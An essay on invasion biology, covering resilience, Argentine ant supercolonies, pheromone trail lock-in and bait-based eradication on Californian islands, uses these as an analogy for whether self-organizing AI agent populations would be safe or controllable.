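# Robustness without benevolence: what biological invasions suggest about self-organizing AI agent populations

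## What robustness, harm and controllability mean

Self-organization is order that arises from local interactions among the parts of a system, without a central controller. Ants build a nest by responding to their neighbours and to what those neighbours have already built, and a forest keeps its mix of trees through competition, fire and insect attack. Self-organizing systems often survive losses that would stop a machine, because many of their parts can stand in for one another.

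An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to work on a task. Many agents that interact or share resources form an agent population, whether or not anyone designed them as a group. One hopeful intuition is that many interacting AIs would settle into a tolerable balance, as the species in an ecosystem supposedly do. That intuition depends on whether systems of many parts that organize themselves and survive shocks are, for that reason, safe for others or easy to manage.

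Invasion biology, the study of species that people carry to new regions and that then spread, has many documented cases relevant to the question. The standard example is the Argentine ant, which thrives without central direction and displaces other ants where it thrives. But the question combines several properties that biologists measure separately.

### Robustness of what, against what

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working or persist under a stated kind of disturbance. Ecologists more often speak of "resilience", which Holling (1973) distinguished from stability in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*. A stable system returns quickly to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance and fluctuates little, while a resilient system absorbs change and persists even if its populations fluctuate widely.

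The spruce budworm, an insect that attacks the fir forests of eastern Canada, has plenty of resilience and almost no stability. Holling counts six outbreaks since the early 1700s, with the insect exceedingly rare in between. Each outbreak kills so much mature fir that the budworm population collapses, and the young fir that grows up afterwards becomes food for the next one. These swings help the insect, its enemies and the forest persist. The lake trout of Lake Michigan had stability but little resilience. The annual catch hovered around six million pounds from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years, and then collapsed, with the trout nearly extinct by the 1950s. Holling argues that fishing had reduced the population's resilience while the catch still looked healthy, so that a small extra loss to a newly arrived predator, the sea lamprey, was enough to cause the collapse.

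Holling also remarks that people readily drive fish stocks to extinction but find it extremely difficult to eradicate the insect pests of crops. Pest populations vary greatly between places and years, and they disperse, so survivors elsewhere can recolonize a field that a farmer has cleared. Pests were therefore among the original examples of high resilience.

A claim of resilience should specify which state persists and which disturbance it withstands. Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001) make this their central demand in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, where they phrase it as resilience "of what to what". Their worked example is a lake in farming country, which can settle into either of two conditions. In the first, the water is clear and low in phosphorus, oxygen near the bottom stays high all summer, and iron compounds hold the phosphorus in the sediment. If enough phosphorus washes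 in from the fields, algae flourish, die and sink. Their decay uses up the oxygen, the iron compounds break down, and the sediment releases its phosphorus, which feeds more algae. Either condition maintains itself once established.

The lake has an unstable equilibrium, a tipping point, between its clear and turbid equilibria. Carpenter and colleagues define the resilience of the clear state as the distance from the clear equilibrium to the tipping point, measured in units of phosphorus in the water. The lake recovers from a pulse of phosphorus smaller than this distance, but a larger pulse pushes it into the turbid state. As phosphorus accumulates in the sediment, the distance shrinks, eventually to zero. From then on, the only way to return to clear water is to reduce the phosphorus in the sediment.

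A lake's turbid state can be resilient in the same sense as its clear state, and the manager of a turbid lake has to break that resilience down. Carpenter and colleagues conclude more generally that resilience "can be desirable or undesirable". They give polluted water supplies and dictatorships as examples of states that lower social welfare but may be very hard to change. They add that a system can persist at the expense of something outside it, as when a region survives a drought only because the state sends in resources.

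The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano treats a tumour as a robust system. Many forms of cancer resist treatment and continue to proliferate, as he writes in *Cancer robustness and therapy strategies* (2011). This is partly because the cells of one tumour differ genetically, so a drug that kills nearly all of them can leave a few that it does not affect, and the tumour regrows from those. Some tumour cells also produce more of a protein that pumps drugs back out. No cell directs any of this. The tumour's ability to grow survives the treatment, and that growth harms the patient. More encouragingly, Kitano also argues that no system can be robust against every possible disturbance, and that systems that withstand some disturbances can be extremely fragile under others.

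### Persistence, impact and response to intervention

These cases call for three separate measurements. Persistence is how well a system keeps going when something disturbs it. Impact is its measured effect, good or bad, on those outside it. Response to intervention is what happens when people try to change, limit or remove it.

An intervention can aim at steering, containment or eradication, and success at one does not guarantee success at another. Steering means changing what a system does without eliminating it, as when farmers cut fertilizer runoff and a lake clears. Containment means keeping a system within set limits of place, number or access. Eradication means removing every member of a population from an area. A park service might fail for decades to eradicate a weed and still keep it out of the next valley.

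A system's response to intervention is distinct from its persistence, although the two overlap when the intervention is eradication. An attempt at eradication is itself a disturbance, so a population that is robust against it is by definition hard to eradicate. But a robust system can still be easy to steer. A heating system with a thermostat holds a room at a steady temperature through a cold night, and a person can still change the temperature easily because someone built in a dial. Whether robustness gets in the way of control therefore depends on whether the features that protect a system from accidents also protect it from people. For crop pests they largely do, since the dispersal that refills a field after a drought also refills it after spraying.

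Removing the original cause also does not always undo the result. In parts of the western United States, cattle grazing and fire prevention let shrubs such as mesquite take over grassland. Holling cites a 17-year experiment which found that once the shrubs were large and dense enough to use up most of the soil moisture, ending the grazing did not bring the grass back, and people had to remove the shrubs.

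The measurements can also differ for a single species, which may be persistent and hard to eradicate but do little harm. Davis (2011) and 18 other ecologists, writing in *Nature*, describe devil's claw, a Mexican plant in northern Australia. Park staff and hundreds of volunteers spent 20 years digging it up by hand along 60 kilometres of creek bed, but failed to eradicate it. The ecologists found little evidence that the plant did enough damage to justify the effort.

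They also describe tamarisk, a Eurasian and African shrub. Americans first welcomed it as an ornamental and a shade tree, then condemned it for using too much scarce water, and from 1942 attacked it with herbicides and bulldozers. Ecologists later found that it uses water at about the same rate as comparable native plants. It has also become the preferred nesting habitat of an endangered bird, the southwestern willow flycatcher.

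The flycatcher benefits from tamarisk, but tamarisk is not benevolent. Benevolence is a disposition to serve the interests of others, which a shrub does not have. The benefit is a by-product of where tamarisk grows and its shape. The difference matters when circumstances change. A benevolent person has a reason to stop helping if the help starts to do damage, but a merely beneficial system has no such reason, and its good effects last only as long as the conditions that produce them. Harm likewise needs no malice. AI agents are a harder case than shrubs because developers try to train helpful dispositions into them. But even if every agent had such a disposition, that would not determine what a whole population of them does.

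### Does "invasive" mean harmful?

Ecologists disagree about whether a species must do harm to be called "invasive". Richardson, Pyšek and colleagues (2000), in *Naturalization and invasion of alien plants*, define the word by spread alone. Their rule of thumb is that an introduced plant that spreads by seed is invasive if it produces reproducing offspring more than 100 metres from the parent plants in under 50 years. For a plant that spreads by roots or runners, the threshold is more than six metres in three years. They estimate that 50 to 80 per cent of invasive plants do enough harm to count as weeds or pests, and that roughly 10 per cent change the character of whole ecosystems. The rest are "benign invaders", whose effects are usually too small to detect. One example is *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small cress used in genetics laboratories.

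Official texts tend to classify species by harm. Under Article 8(h) of the Convention on Biological Diversity, as Richardson and colleagues quote it, governments are asked to prevent, control or eradicate alien species that "threaten ecosystems, habitats or species". That passage doesn't use the word "invasive", but the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) adopted a definition in 1999 that required an invasive species to threaten native biological diversity. The definition in an American executive order of the same year required actual or likely harm to the economy, the environment or human health.

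A disagreement about values underlies the definitions. Richardson and colleagues themselves observe that the word "invasion" suggests aggression and assault. Davis and the other signatories objected to such military metaphors and, more fundamentally, to judging a species by whether it is native. They accepted that some introductions do terrible damage, such as that of avian malaria, which was probably brought to Hawaii with imported birds and has killed off more than half of the islands' native bird species. But the mountain pine beetle, the insect then suspected of killing the most trees in North America, is native. They argued that managers should set priorities by benefit and harm and pay much less attention to origin.

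A month later Simberloff (2011), in *Non-natives*, replied on behalf of 141 scientists that Davis had attacked "two straw men". According to the reply, most conservation biologists oppose only the introduced species that threaten something, and they know that others are useful. Shackelford and colleagues (2013) were less sure. They agreed that the field had come to talk more about impact, but found it unclear how far this shift reflected changed attitudes and how far it reflected limited money and political appeal.

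If both sides accept impact as the test, they still disagree about how soon anyone can apply it. Simberloff's best argument is that harm can be slow to appear. The Brazilian pepper shrub did not show its severe effects in Florida until decades after its introduction, so a lack of visible harm in the early years is weak evidence that a species is harmless. Davis and the others grant that a harmless newcomer may become harmful later, but answer that a native may too. That is true, but it does not solve the problem for someone who has to decide about a newcomer while it is still rare.

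The two sides also drew opposite lessons about eradication from the same islands. Davis reported that only four of 30 planned plant eradications in the Galápagos since 1996 had succeeded, while Simberloff reported that 27 invasive species were gone from the archipelago. These figures can both be right, since Davis gave a success rate for plants and Simberloff counted successes without counting failures. Neither figure is much help in predicting whether an attempt to eradicate some other species would succeed.

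Defining "invasive" by spread is more useful for comparing cases. If the word already means "harmful", the finding that a successful invader does harm is true by definition.

### Stages of an invasion, and the threshold for survival

An invasion has three broad stages: arrival, establishment and spread. Richardson and colleagues describe them as a series of barriers that a plant must cross. A plant arrives when people carry it across a major geographical barrier, such as an ocean. It establishes itself when it can survive the local conditions and reproduce regularly enough to sustain a population without help. It spreads when its offspring get well away from the original site and cope with the conditions there. Most introduced plants fail at one of these barriers. Some persist as "casuals", which flower and may even set seed but disappear unless people keep bringing in more. Even an established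 plant may be pushed back to local extinction by a change in climate.

Small populations are also subject to the Allee effect, which means that individuals do better when there are more of them. The usual reasons, which Holling gives, are that at very low densities animals have trouble finding mates and lose any benefits of living in a group. In the weak form of the effect, a sparse population still grows, but more slowly. In the strong form, a population that falls below a certain threshold shrinks until it dies out.

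An invented example shows why this matters for control. Suppose that an insect population grows by 20 per cent a generation whenever it has more than 100 members, and shrinks by 20 per cent a generation whenever it has fewer. A control team finds 1,000 insects and kills 85 per cent of them. The remaining 150 become 180, then 216, then 259, and within 11 generations the population has passed 1,000 again. If the team kills 92 per cent, the remaining 80 become 64, then 51, then 41, and after about 20 generations none are left, even though the team never had to find those last 80. Without the threshold, the 80 would also have grown by 20 per cent a generation, and would have passed 1,000 again in 14 generations.

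A founding group that starts below the threshold also dies out on its own. Holling's models contain a second, higher threshold that works in the invader's favour. Predators may hold a population at a low level for years, until a run of good seasons lifts it past the point where they can keep up, and it then climbs to a much higher level. Holling explains the budworm outbreaks this way, so a long period of low numbers does not prove that a population is under control. Species that can reproduce alone, such as plants that regrow from a piece of root, may have no lower threshold, and in that case an eradication team does have to find every survivor.

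## Argentine ant supercolonies: how they work and what they do to other species

The Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, is a dark brown ant about two millimetres long, native to South America. Trading ships carried it abroad in the late nineteenth century. It turned up in New Orleans in 1891 and had reached California by 1907 (Buczkowski, Vargo and Silverman, 2004, *The diminutive supercolony*). It now lives on six continents and many oceanic islands. In southern California, people call exterminators about it more often than about any other pest. In Argentina it is "surprisingly difficult to find", according to the biologist Ted Case, whose team had worked in both places (quoted in McDonald, 2000, *Success of Introduced Argentine Ants Tied to Reduced Genetic Variation*).

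### Many queens, many nests

In most ant species a colony is a family with one queen or a few, and its workers attack ants from neighbouring colonies. Argentine ant nests hold far more queens, so no single death can end the colony. When Buczkowski and colleagues set up laboratory colonies, most of them from a single field nest, each contained 10,000 to 15,000 workers and a few hundred queens.

Young queens mate inside the nest where they were born instead of flying away, a few days after they emerge as adults. New nests form by budding, in which some queens and workers walk to a nearby site and settle there. Ants continue to move between the old and new nests. Because a bud starts as a functioning group, it may avoid the sparse early stage at which the Allee effect wipes out many small founding populations.

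Argentine ant colonies spread slowly by budding on foot and depend on people to carry them long distances. Border officials in New Zealand intercepted the ants 37 times in 21 years. Vogel, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *The worldwide expansion of the Argentine ant*, compared the DNA of ants from 45 localities and concluded that the introduced populations descend from at least seven separate departures from the native range. Many later populations came from places that the ant had already invaded. One source colony in South America gave rise to a large share of the introduced populations worldwide.

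A supercolony is a population of ants in many connected nests whose members do not fight one another. *Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant* (Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues, 2006) adds that it has too many nests for ants from distant ones ever to cooperate directly. Moffett (2019) says the dominant Californian supercolony stretches 1,000 kilometres, from San Francisco to the Mexican border, and thinks it might contain a trillion ants. The same supercolony spans 6,000 kilometres in Europe and 2,800 in Australia.

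Despite these lengths, food and workers move only short distances. *Is cooperation relevant to ant invasiveness?* (Devegili, Forero-Chavez and colleagues, 2025) cites field research in which groups of nests shared food across areas of roughly 650 square metres. A supercolony is thus a very large number of small local networks whose members tolerate one another. This helps make the supercolony robust, because if someone kills all the ants in one valley, the ants in the next valley lose nothing they depend on and can recolonize the cleared area.

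### Recognition by scent

Ants recognize colony members by a blend of waxy compounds, called cuticular hydrocarbons, on their bodies. Members of one colony carry similar blends. A worker taps another ant with its antennae and accepts or attacks it depending on its blend.

Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002), in *Evolution of supercolonies*, tested how far this acceptance extends. In the spring of 2000 they collected about 5,000 workers from one nest in each of 33 populations, along 6,000 kilometres of coast from Italy to the Atlantic shore of Spain. They put two workers from different populations in a small vial for ten minutes and scored their behaviour on a six-point scale, from ignoring each other to prolonged fighting. The observers did not know which populations the ants came from. The team also compared the ants' DNA.

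In 98 per cent of the trials, the ants either fought hard or showed no hostility. Three populations in eastern Spain belonged to one supercolony, which the team called Catalonian, and the other 30 belonged to the main supercolony. Ants from the same supercolony never fought, however far apart their nests were. Workers inspected distant members no more closely than their own nestmates, tapping each other about nine times in ten minutes in both cases. When the team paired a Catalonian ant with one from the main supercolony, 235 of 241 trials ended in a death.

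Ants could in principle pick up their scent from food or nest material, in which case colonies would be at peace because they shared surroundings. To check this, Giraud and colleagues kept colonies under the same laboratory conditions and repeated the tests after six and 18 months. Argentine ant workers live for less than a year, so by the 18-month test every worker had grown up in the laboratory. Ants from different supercolonies still killed each other in every trial. The scent differences between supercolonies are therefore largely inherited.

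Argentine ants from different continents can also tolerate one another. For *The global expansion of a single ant supercolony*, van Wilgenburg, Torres and Tsutsui (2010) shipped live ants from nine supercolonies to a quarantine laboratory in Berkeley and paired them for three minutes at a time. Ants from the large Californian supercolony showed no aggression towards ants from Europe, Japan or New Zealand in 50 trials each, and were aggressive towards Australian ants in four of 50. They were aggressive in 42 of 50 trials against ants from a smaller supercolony in southern California, only a few hundred kilometres away. The tolerant populations also had similar body-surface chemicals and DNA. Van Wilgenburg and colleagues conclude that the largest populations on several continents descend from one ancestral colony and have barely changed in behaviour or scent in over a century.

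They suggest that continual traffic may keep the populations alike. Stowaways can join an established population only if they smell right, so each new arrival reinforces the existing scent. But this genetic uniformity could make the ants easier to control, because a uniform population is less likely to evolve resistance to a disease or parasite that people release against it. This is still only a prediction, but it would be a fragility of the kind Kitano described.

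### Why don't the nests fight?

Two early explanations assumed that Argentine ants had lost their aggression after leaving South America. *Behavioral and genetic differentiation between native and introduced populations* (Suarez, Tsutsui and colleagues, 1999) describes the field observations that started the research behind them: nests in Argentina fought their neighbours, and nests in California did not. McDonald writes that ants from San Diego would be welcome in a San Francisco nest, while in Argentina an ant moved 200 metres might be torn apart.

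Neil Tsutsui, Andrew Suarez, David Holway and Ted Case proposed the first explanation in *Reduced genetic variation and the success of an invasive species* (2000). Introduced populations descend from a few founders, which carry only a small sample of the species' genetic variants. Biologists call this a genetic bottleneck. If the founders' descendants all inherit much the same scent genes, they smell alike and don't fight because they can't tell one another apart from family. The team found that the native ants were about twice as genetically diverse as the Californian ones. The proposal that lost diversity had helped the Californian population attracted a good deal of interest because biologists usually expect such a loss to be harmful.

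Giraud and colleagues doubted that the European bottleneck had been severe enough. Across 17 stretches of DNA, the European ants had only 28 per cent fewer variants than a native population. Simulations suggested that at least six to 13 unrelated, mated queens must have founded the European populations. Populations within the main supercolony also differed considerably in their DNA, yet did not fight, and genetically distant pairs were no more hostile than closer ones. The ants could still recognize strangers, since Catalonian ants died in fights with them.

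Giraud and colleagues proposed instead that selection removes rare scents, a process they called "genetic cleansing". In a new country, away from its usual parasites and competitors, the ant multiplies until nests stand close together. Workers from different colonies then meet constantly, and defending a territory takes a lot of effort. A colony with a common scent meets many neighbours that smell the same, so it fights less and raises more workers than a colony with a rare scent. Over generations the rare scents disappear, until one is left across a whole region. This process would remove diversity from the scent genes but leave the rest of the genome mostly unchanged, which fits what they found in Europe.

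Buczkowski and colleagues found support for the bottleneck by comparing Argentine ants in the southeastern United States and California. They sampled 16 sites across 700 kilometres in each region and tested every pair of sites within each region. Encounters between colonies led to fighting 86 per cent of the time in the Southeast and never in California. The southeastern ants had 47 genetic variants at the seven places in the genome that the team examined, and the Californian ants had 23, all of which also occurred in the Southeast. The team inferred that ants were introduced to the Southeast several times and that a small part of that population then moved on to California, which would have reduced the Californian ants' genetic diversity twice.

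Pedersen and colleagues analysed 158 nests from ten populations, four in the native range and six outside it, and found supercolonies in both ranges. Even in Argentina, ants in the same nest were on average no more closely related than any two members of the supercolony. The important difference was size. Native supercolonies were 25 to 500 metres across, several orders of magnitude smaller than the introduced ones. Nests a few hundred metres apart in Argentina therefore often belong to different supercolonies, and a biologist who sees their ants fight may conclude that every nest defends itself against every other.

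If they are right, the ants had little aggression to lose, and we need to explain instead how supercolonies that stay small at home grow so large abroad. This seems the better reading of the evidence. Vogel and colleagues surveyed supercolonies worldwide and found that native and introduced ones overlap widely in genetic diversity, though the introduced ones have less on average. They concluded that the native ants were already equipped to invade, particularly in disturbed habitats, and needed only an opportunity.

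The two older explanations may still help account for how large supercolonies grow. When many different founders arrive, as in the southeastern states, they bring several scents and set up several rival supercolonies. A single supercolony can spread until it reaches the sea or the desert if the founders are few and similar.

In the ants' native range, the main check on a supercolony seems to be competition from other supercolonies. *Dynamics and Genetic Structure of Argentine Ant Supercolonies in Their Native Range* (Vogel, Pedersen and colleagues, 2009) compared samples from 1999 and 2005 and estimated that about a third of the supercolonies there are replaced every year, probably through strong competition. Pedersen and colleagues think that this turnover also keeps the ants cooperative. Workers in a supercolony help raise unrelated young, so a mutant that contributed less and reproduced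 more could spread through the supercolony. In Argentina, a supercolony full of such mutants would soon lose territory to its neighbours. The supercolony that covers most of California has few neighbours, and it is not known whether it can stay cooperative for thousands of years with so few.

### Where supercolonies meet

Argentine ants cooperate within supercolonies that can span thousands of kilometres, but they fight where two supercolonies meet. In Spain, some nests of the Catalonian and main supercolonies are less than 30 metres apart. Pedersen and colleagues report that none of the 332 ants examined from this contact zone had mixed parentage. Workers attack foreign males and queens as well as foreign workers, according to *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva*, a study of another invasive species with similar borders. This hostility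 prevents interbreeding that might have blended the two supercolonies' scents and ended the fighting.

Supercolony borders can also run through a single district. Mothapo and Wossler (2011), in *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant*, sampled three nests at each of eight sites in the Western Cape of South Africa. Ants from seven of the sites mostly tolerated one another. At the eighth, the village of Elim, one nest was hostile to the site's other two nests. In tests against ants from elsewhere, six to nine trials out of ten turned aggressive. Its ants also had a distinct mixture of chemicals on their bodies. Mothapo and Wossler inferred that the species had entered the region at least twice.

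The Japanese city of Kobe has four supercolonies around its port. When researchers found a new population inland, in Nara, they tested which supercolony it belonged to by seeing which ants fought each other. *Undesirable dispersal via a river pathway of a single Argentine ant supercolony* (2023) describes how they put groups of five ants together. Groups from different parts of Nara ignored each other, but Nara ants fought ferociously with ants from three of the four Kobe supercolonies.

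One supercolony dominates in California, Europe, Japan and several other regions, with smaller ones beside it. Van Wilgenburg and colleagues suggest that it may have arrived first and kept later arrivals out, or that it may be a stronger competitor. In support of the second explanation, they cite experiments in which ants from the large Californian supercolony were more likely than ants from four smaller ones to start a fight and to survive it.

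The globally dominant supercolony may also eat a wider range of food. Seko, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Intraspecific differences in the invasion success of the Argentine ant Linepithema humile*, measured carbon and nitrogen isotopes, which reflect diet, in ants from the four Kobe supercolonies. The spread of values in the dominant supercolony was about 11 per cent of the spread among other arthropods at the same site, compared with between 5 and 7 per cent in the other three. Diet breadth rose with worldwide success, but four supercolonies are too few to establish much, and Seko and colleagues state that they have not shown a cause.

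### How a trail forms, and why it can stick

Argentine ant foragers leave a scent, called a pheromone, on the ground as they walk, and other foragers tend to follow it and add to it. This organizes the traffic between nests and food without any ant directing it. Coordination through marks left in a shared environment is called stigmergy, and groups of AI agents have used posted messages in a comparable way.

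Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues (1997), in a review of self-organization in social insects, describe four requirements for it. Positive feedback amplifies small differences, as when a marked trail attracts ants that mark it further. Negative feedback limits this growth when food runs out, the path becomes crowded or no more foragers are available. Random behaviour creates the first small differences and lets ants discover new food. Finally, there must be enough ants, because a small group cannot renew a quickly evaporating scent before the trail fades.

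The standard demonstration uses a bridge with two equally long branches between a nest and some food. The first ants choose at random. By chance a few more take one branch, their scent draws others, and soon most of the colony uses it. Deneubourg, Aron and Goss (1990), in *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant*, described the choice with a formula. If A and B are the numbers of ants that have already taken each branch, the probability that the next ant takes branch A is

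P(A) = (k + A)^n / [(k + A)^n + (k + B)^n]

The constant k stands for the attraction of an unmarked branch. The larger it is, the more ants must pass before their scent has much influence. The constant n measures how sharply ants respond to a difference between the branches.

Suppose that k is 20 and n is 2. The first ant is equally likely to take either branch. After 30 ants have taken branch A and 10 have taken branch B, the two terms are 50² = 2,500 and 30² = 900, so the next ant takes branch A with probability 2,500/3,400, or about 0.74. This is close to branch A's three-quarter share of past traffic. If the counts rise to 300 and 100, branch A's share is unchanged, but the probability rises to 0.88, so its lead widens. With these constants, a small lead starts to grow once about 40 ants have crossed. Before then, the choices are too close to random for a lead to take hold.

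The formula, which describes a crowd, has some basis in how individual ants behave. *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants* (2012) reports experiments in which single ants responded to the relative difference between scent concentrations. When the researchers added some randomness to each ant's walking direction, they could derive an S-shaped curve like Deneubourg's from that response.

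When both branches are open from the start, the colony usually finds the shorter one. The first ants to take it get home sooner, so it collects marks from returning ants while those on the long branch are still walking. No ant has to compare the lengths. But Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, also offered colonies the long branch first and added the short one later, and the colonies stayed on the long branch. Bonabeau and colleagues explain that it was by then too strongly marked for the colonies to leave.

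The same formula shows how strongly an existing trail can keep ants on the longer path. If 200 ants have used the long path when the short one opens, the next ant takes the long path with a probability of 220²/(220² + 20²), or about 0.99. Fewer than one ant in a hundred tries the short path, and the marks those ants leave there make almost no difference.

The lock-in comes from how Argentine ants find their way, and other ants can escape it. Workers of the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, remember the direction of the nest or the food. Halfway along a long detour, they often detect that they are heading almost at right angles to their goal, and many turn round. Bonabeau and colleagues report that combining individual memory with scent trails lets the colony switch to a short branch that appears late.

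In *Optimisation in a natural system* (2011), Chris Reid, David Sumpter and Madeleine Beekman reported what looks like the opposite result with Argentine ants. They turned the possible moves of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with stacked discs, into a maze with a nest at one end and food at the other. Once the colonies had found a route, the researchers blocked parts of the maze and opened new ones. The colonies found new routes, and those that had explored the maze before the food appeared, leaving scent throughout it, adapted better.

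These results are compatible because the ants faced different changes. Goss's colonies still had a path that led to food, so ants kept following and reinforcing it. In the maze, the old route ended at a barrier, so ants that followed the scent had to search again. Trail-laying is therefore robust to the loss of a route but, in the same colonies, poor at adopting a better one. Blocking the old path is a more effective way to redirect a trail than offering a better path, but the new feedback will still determine where the ants settle.

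### From peace inside to harm outside

Bonabeau and colleagues remark that self-organized systems "are not necessarily adaptive or even cooperative". Where insects have cooperative forms, natural selection favoured them because they served the colony. The effects on everything else are by-products, and in the Argentine ant's case many are severe.

Native ants suffer most directly. Tsutsui (2001) lists five field studies of their displacement, the earliest from 1971. In one of these, David Holway (1999) compared the Argentine ant with the native ants it was replacing in northern California. The native species tended to be good at either finding food quickly or defending it, but not both. Argentine ants did well at both. Individual workers were not exceptional fighters, but a colony could send enough of them to take over the food. In California, Argentine ants displace some ants that are ten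 times their size.

Those numbers come largely from the peace within the supercolony. A colony that does not fight its neighbours loses no workers to them and does not have to guard a border. Giraud and colleagues cite experiments in which colonies with peaceful neighbours produced more workers and competed better than colonies with hostile ones. The extra workers then take food and nest sites from other species, so the peace inside the supercolony contributes to the damage outside it. An observer who saw only how the nests treat each other would see an extraordinarily cooperative society, but could not tell from this how it treats native ants.

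Cooperation over food may add to the advantage, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Devegili and colleagues found cooperative transport, in which several ants carry an object too large for one, in all five of the ant species that conservationists rank among the world's worst invaders. They also reanalysed feeding tests on 44 Asian species and reported a statistically significant association. All four of the invasive species carried food cooperatively at least some of the time, compared with 24 of the 40 others. But four is a small sample. Since 28 of the 44 species carried food cooperatively, four species picked at random would all do so about 15 per cent of the time.

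In a field experiment, Devegili and colleagues compared Argentine ants in a Los Angeles botanical garden with *Dorymyrmex tener*, a similar but non-invasive ant, in Patagonia. They placed pieces of paper soaked in ham juice 30 centimetres from a nest entrance and filmed for up to ten minutes. Argentine ants removed 91 per cent of the baits from the test area and *Dorymyrmex* removed 77 per cent. The Argentine ants also headed more directly for the nest, but they were no faster and frequently got stuck pulling in opposite directions. Because the two species lived on different continents, and all the Argentine ants came from three spots in one garden, the result might reflect the places as much as the species. The researchers acknowledge both limits. The experiment fits the idea that invasive ants cooperate unusually well, but a fair test would need many more species and sites where invasive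 and native ants live side by side.

Argentine ants also affect animals that eat the native ants they displace. The coastal horned lizard of California feeds on the larger native ants. McDonald reported in 2000 that the lizard had declined by 50 per cent in recent years, but that figure does not separate the effect of the ants from other pressures. Andrew Suarez and Ted Case (2002) gave more direct evidence by raising young horned lizards on different diets. Lizards that ate native ants grew, while those that ate Argentine ants, or the mixture of prey typical of an invaded site, had zero or negative growth.

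Argentine ants can also harm plants without attacking them. In the fynbos, a shrubland in South Africa with exceptional plant diversity, many plants depend on native ants to carry off and bury their seeds, which protects the seeds from fire and from animals that eat them. Mothapo and Wossler describe how Argentine ants displace the native ants there and disrupt these partnerships. Caroline Christian (2001) found that they mainly displaced the species that were best at dispersing and burying large seeds, while some native ants that handle small seeds persisted. The plant community changed as a result, with a disproportionate loss of large-seeded plants.

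Argentine ants damage crops by protecting insects that feed on them and by destroying fruit and buds, according to Giraud and colleagues. Pedersen and colleagues count five ant species among the 17 land invertebrates on a list of the world's worst invaders, and all five form supercolonies or probably do.

The amount of harm Argentine ants do still depends on their surroundings. In North Carolina, Buczkowski and colleagues found them almost entirely in small urban patches of less than 2,500 square metres. The researchers suspect that winters colder than California's, competition from the red imported fire ant (another South American invader), or both limit their spread. Fighting between Argentine ant colonies, which occurs in the Southeast, could also keep their numbers down, so we can't tell from these patches how much of the ant's dominance elsewhere comes from the lack of fighting within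 supercolonies.

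## Attempts to remove invasive ants

Killing the workers that people see does little lasting harm to an Argentine ant colony, because the queens stay in the nests and keep laying eggs. But workers share the food they gather with the whole colony, and they will also share poison if it tastes like food and acts slowly enough.

### Poison that the colony delivers to itself

The Nature Conservancy, a conservation group that manages much of Santa Cruz Island off southern California, built its method on the ants' habit of sharing food. Science for Conservation's *Invasive Ant Removal* explains that most pesticides on the market kill foraging workers quickly, and the infestation rebounds because the queens survive. The Conservancy's bait is sugar water with a low dose of insecticide. A worker drinks it, carries it back to the nest and feeds it to other ants, including the queens, which eventually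 die.

*Behavioral Effects of Low Concentrations of Boric Acid and Thiamethoxam Baits* (2026) says a liquid bait must, among other things, kill over three to four days and not deter feeding. A faster poison would kill workers before they had passed much of it on to other ants. Workers can also spread the insecticide fipronil by touch, rubbing it off on one another before they die, according to *Use of an Argentine Ant, Linepithema humile, Semiochemical*.

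Hoffmann and Hagedorn (2014), in *Quantification of supercolonial traits in the yellow crazy ant, Anoplolepis gracilipes*, measured how far shared food travels in this species, which also forms supercolonies. At sites in northern Australia, they put out red dye near one nest, then collected and dissected workers from the nests around it. The dye had moved up to 13 metres within 24 hours and 32 metres after four days, and it moved further and faster where ants and nests were denser. Red imported fire ant nests, by contrast, share little food, and only over very short distances, even in the form of the species with many queens to a nest. A team that baits fire ants therefore has to reach nearly every nest, while a dense supercolony of Argentine or crazy ants will carry the poison across small gaps in the baiting.

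Argentine ants have some defence against bait. For *Ants evade harmful food by active abandonment*, researchers at the University of Buenos Aires set out two sugar feeders near busy trails on the campus and then laced one with boric acid. Six hours later, fewer ants were walking to the poisoned feeder, while traffic to the clean one had not changed. Ants that had drunk the poison in the laboratory were still alive after six hours, so forager deaths could not explain the drop. The colonies had stopped using that path and avoided it for days. The researchers used more boric acid than pest controllers should, partly to speed up this response, so ants may take longer to abandon a properly dosed bait.

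Supercolonies also differ in how well they withstand a given poison. *Undesirable dispersal via a river pathway of a single Argentine ant supercolony* reports that the ants in the Japanese city of Nara appear to belong to a supercolony that is less sensitive to fipronil than other supercolonies. A uniform population may be slow to evolve resistance, but this does little to help eradication if its founders already had some tolerance.

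### Santa Cruz Island and Tiritiri Matangi

Argentine ants probably reached Santa Cruz Island in the 1960s, but nobody discovered them until 1996. They came to occupy four areas totalling about 1,200 acres (490 hectares), according to the National Park Service's *Management of Non-native Argentine Ants on Santa Cruz Island*. That is only about two per cent of the island. The invaders could eliminate most of the island's 33 native ant species.

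*Protocols for Argentine ant eradication in conservation areas* (Boser, Hanna and colleagues, 2017) describes the first large treatments. A helicopter scattered water-absorbing beads over 74 hectares and a 50-metre buffer. The beads had been soaked in sugar water containing six parts per million of the insecticide thiamethoxam, and ants could drink from the surface of a bead for about a day before it dried out. The helicopter made 14 drops between June 2013 and September 2014, and within four months of treatment the team could no longer detect the ants. Treatment cost about $1,400 a hectare, and the team's preferred way of searching for survivors cost another $500 a hectare. At those rates, treating and searching all 490 hectares once would cost a little over $900,000.

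Argentine ants remain on part of Santa Cruz Island. LAist's *Fighting invasive ants on Santa Cruz Island* reports that the Conservancy cut the infestation from more than 1,000 acres to fewer than 100 in under a decade, and that it was to receive nearly $815,000 from the federal government to continue. Results were similar on San Clemente Island, further south. In *Argentine Ant (Linepithema humile, Mayr) Eradication Efforts on San Clemente Island*, Merrill, Boser and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of bait on 177 hectares. The share of monitoring points where they detected ants fell from 17.9 per cent before treatment to 3.7 per cent a year afterwards. That would be good control for most pests, but Argentine ants spread again from any that survive.

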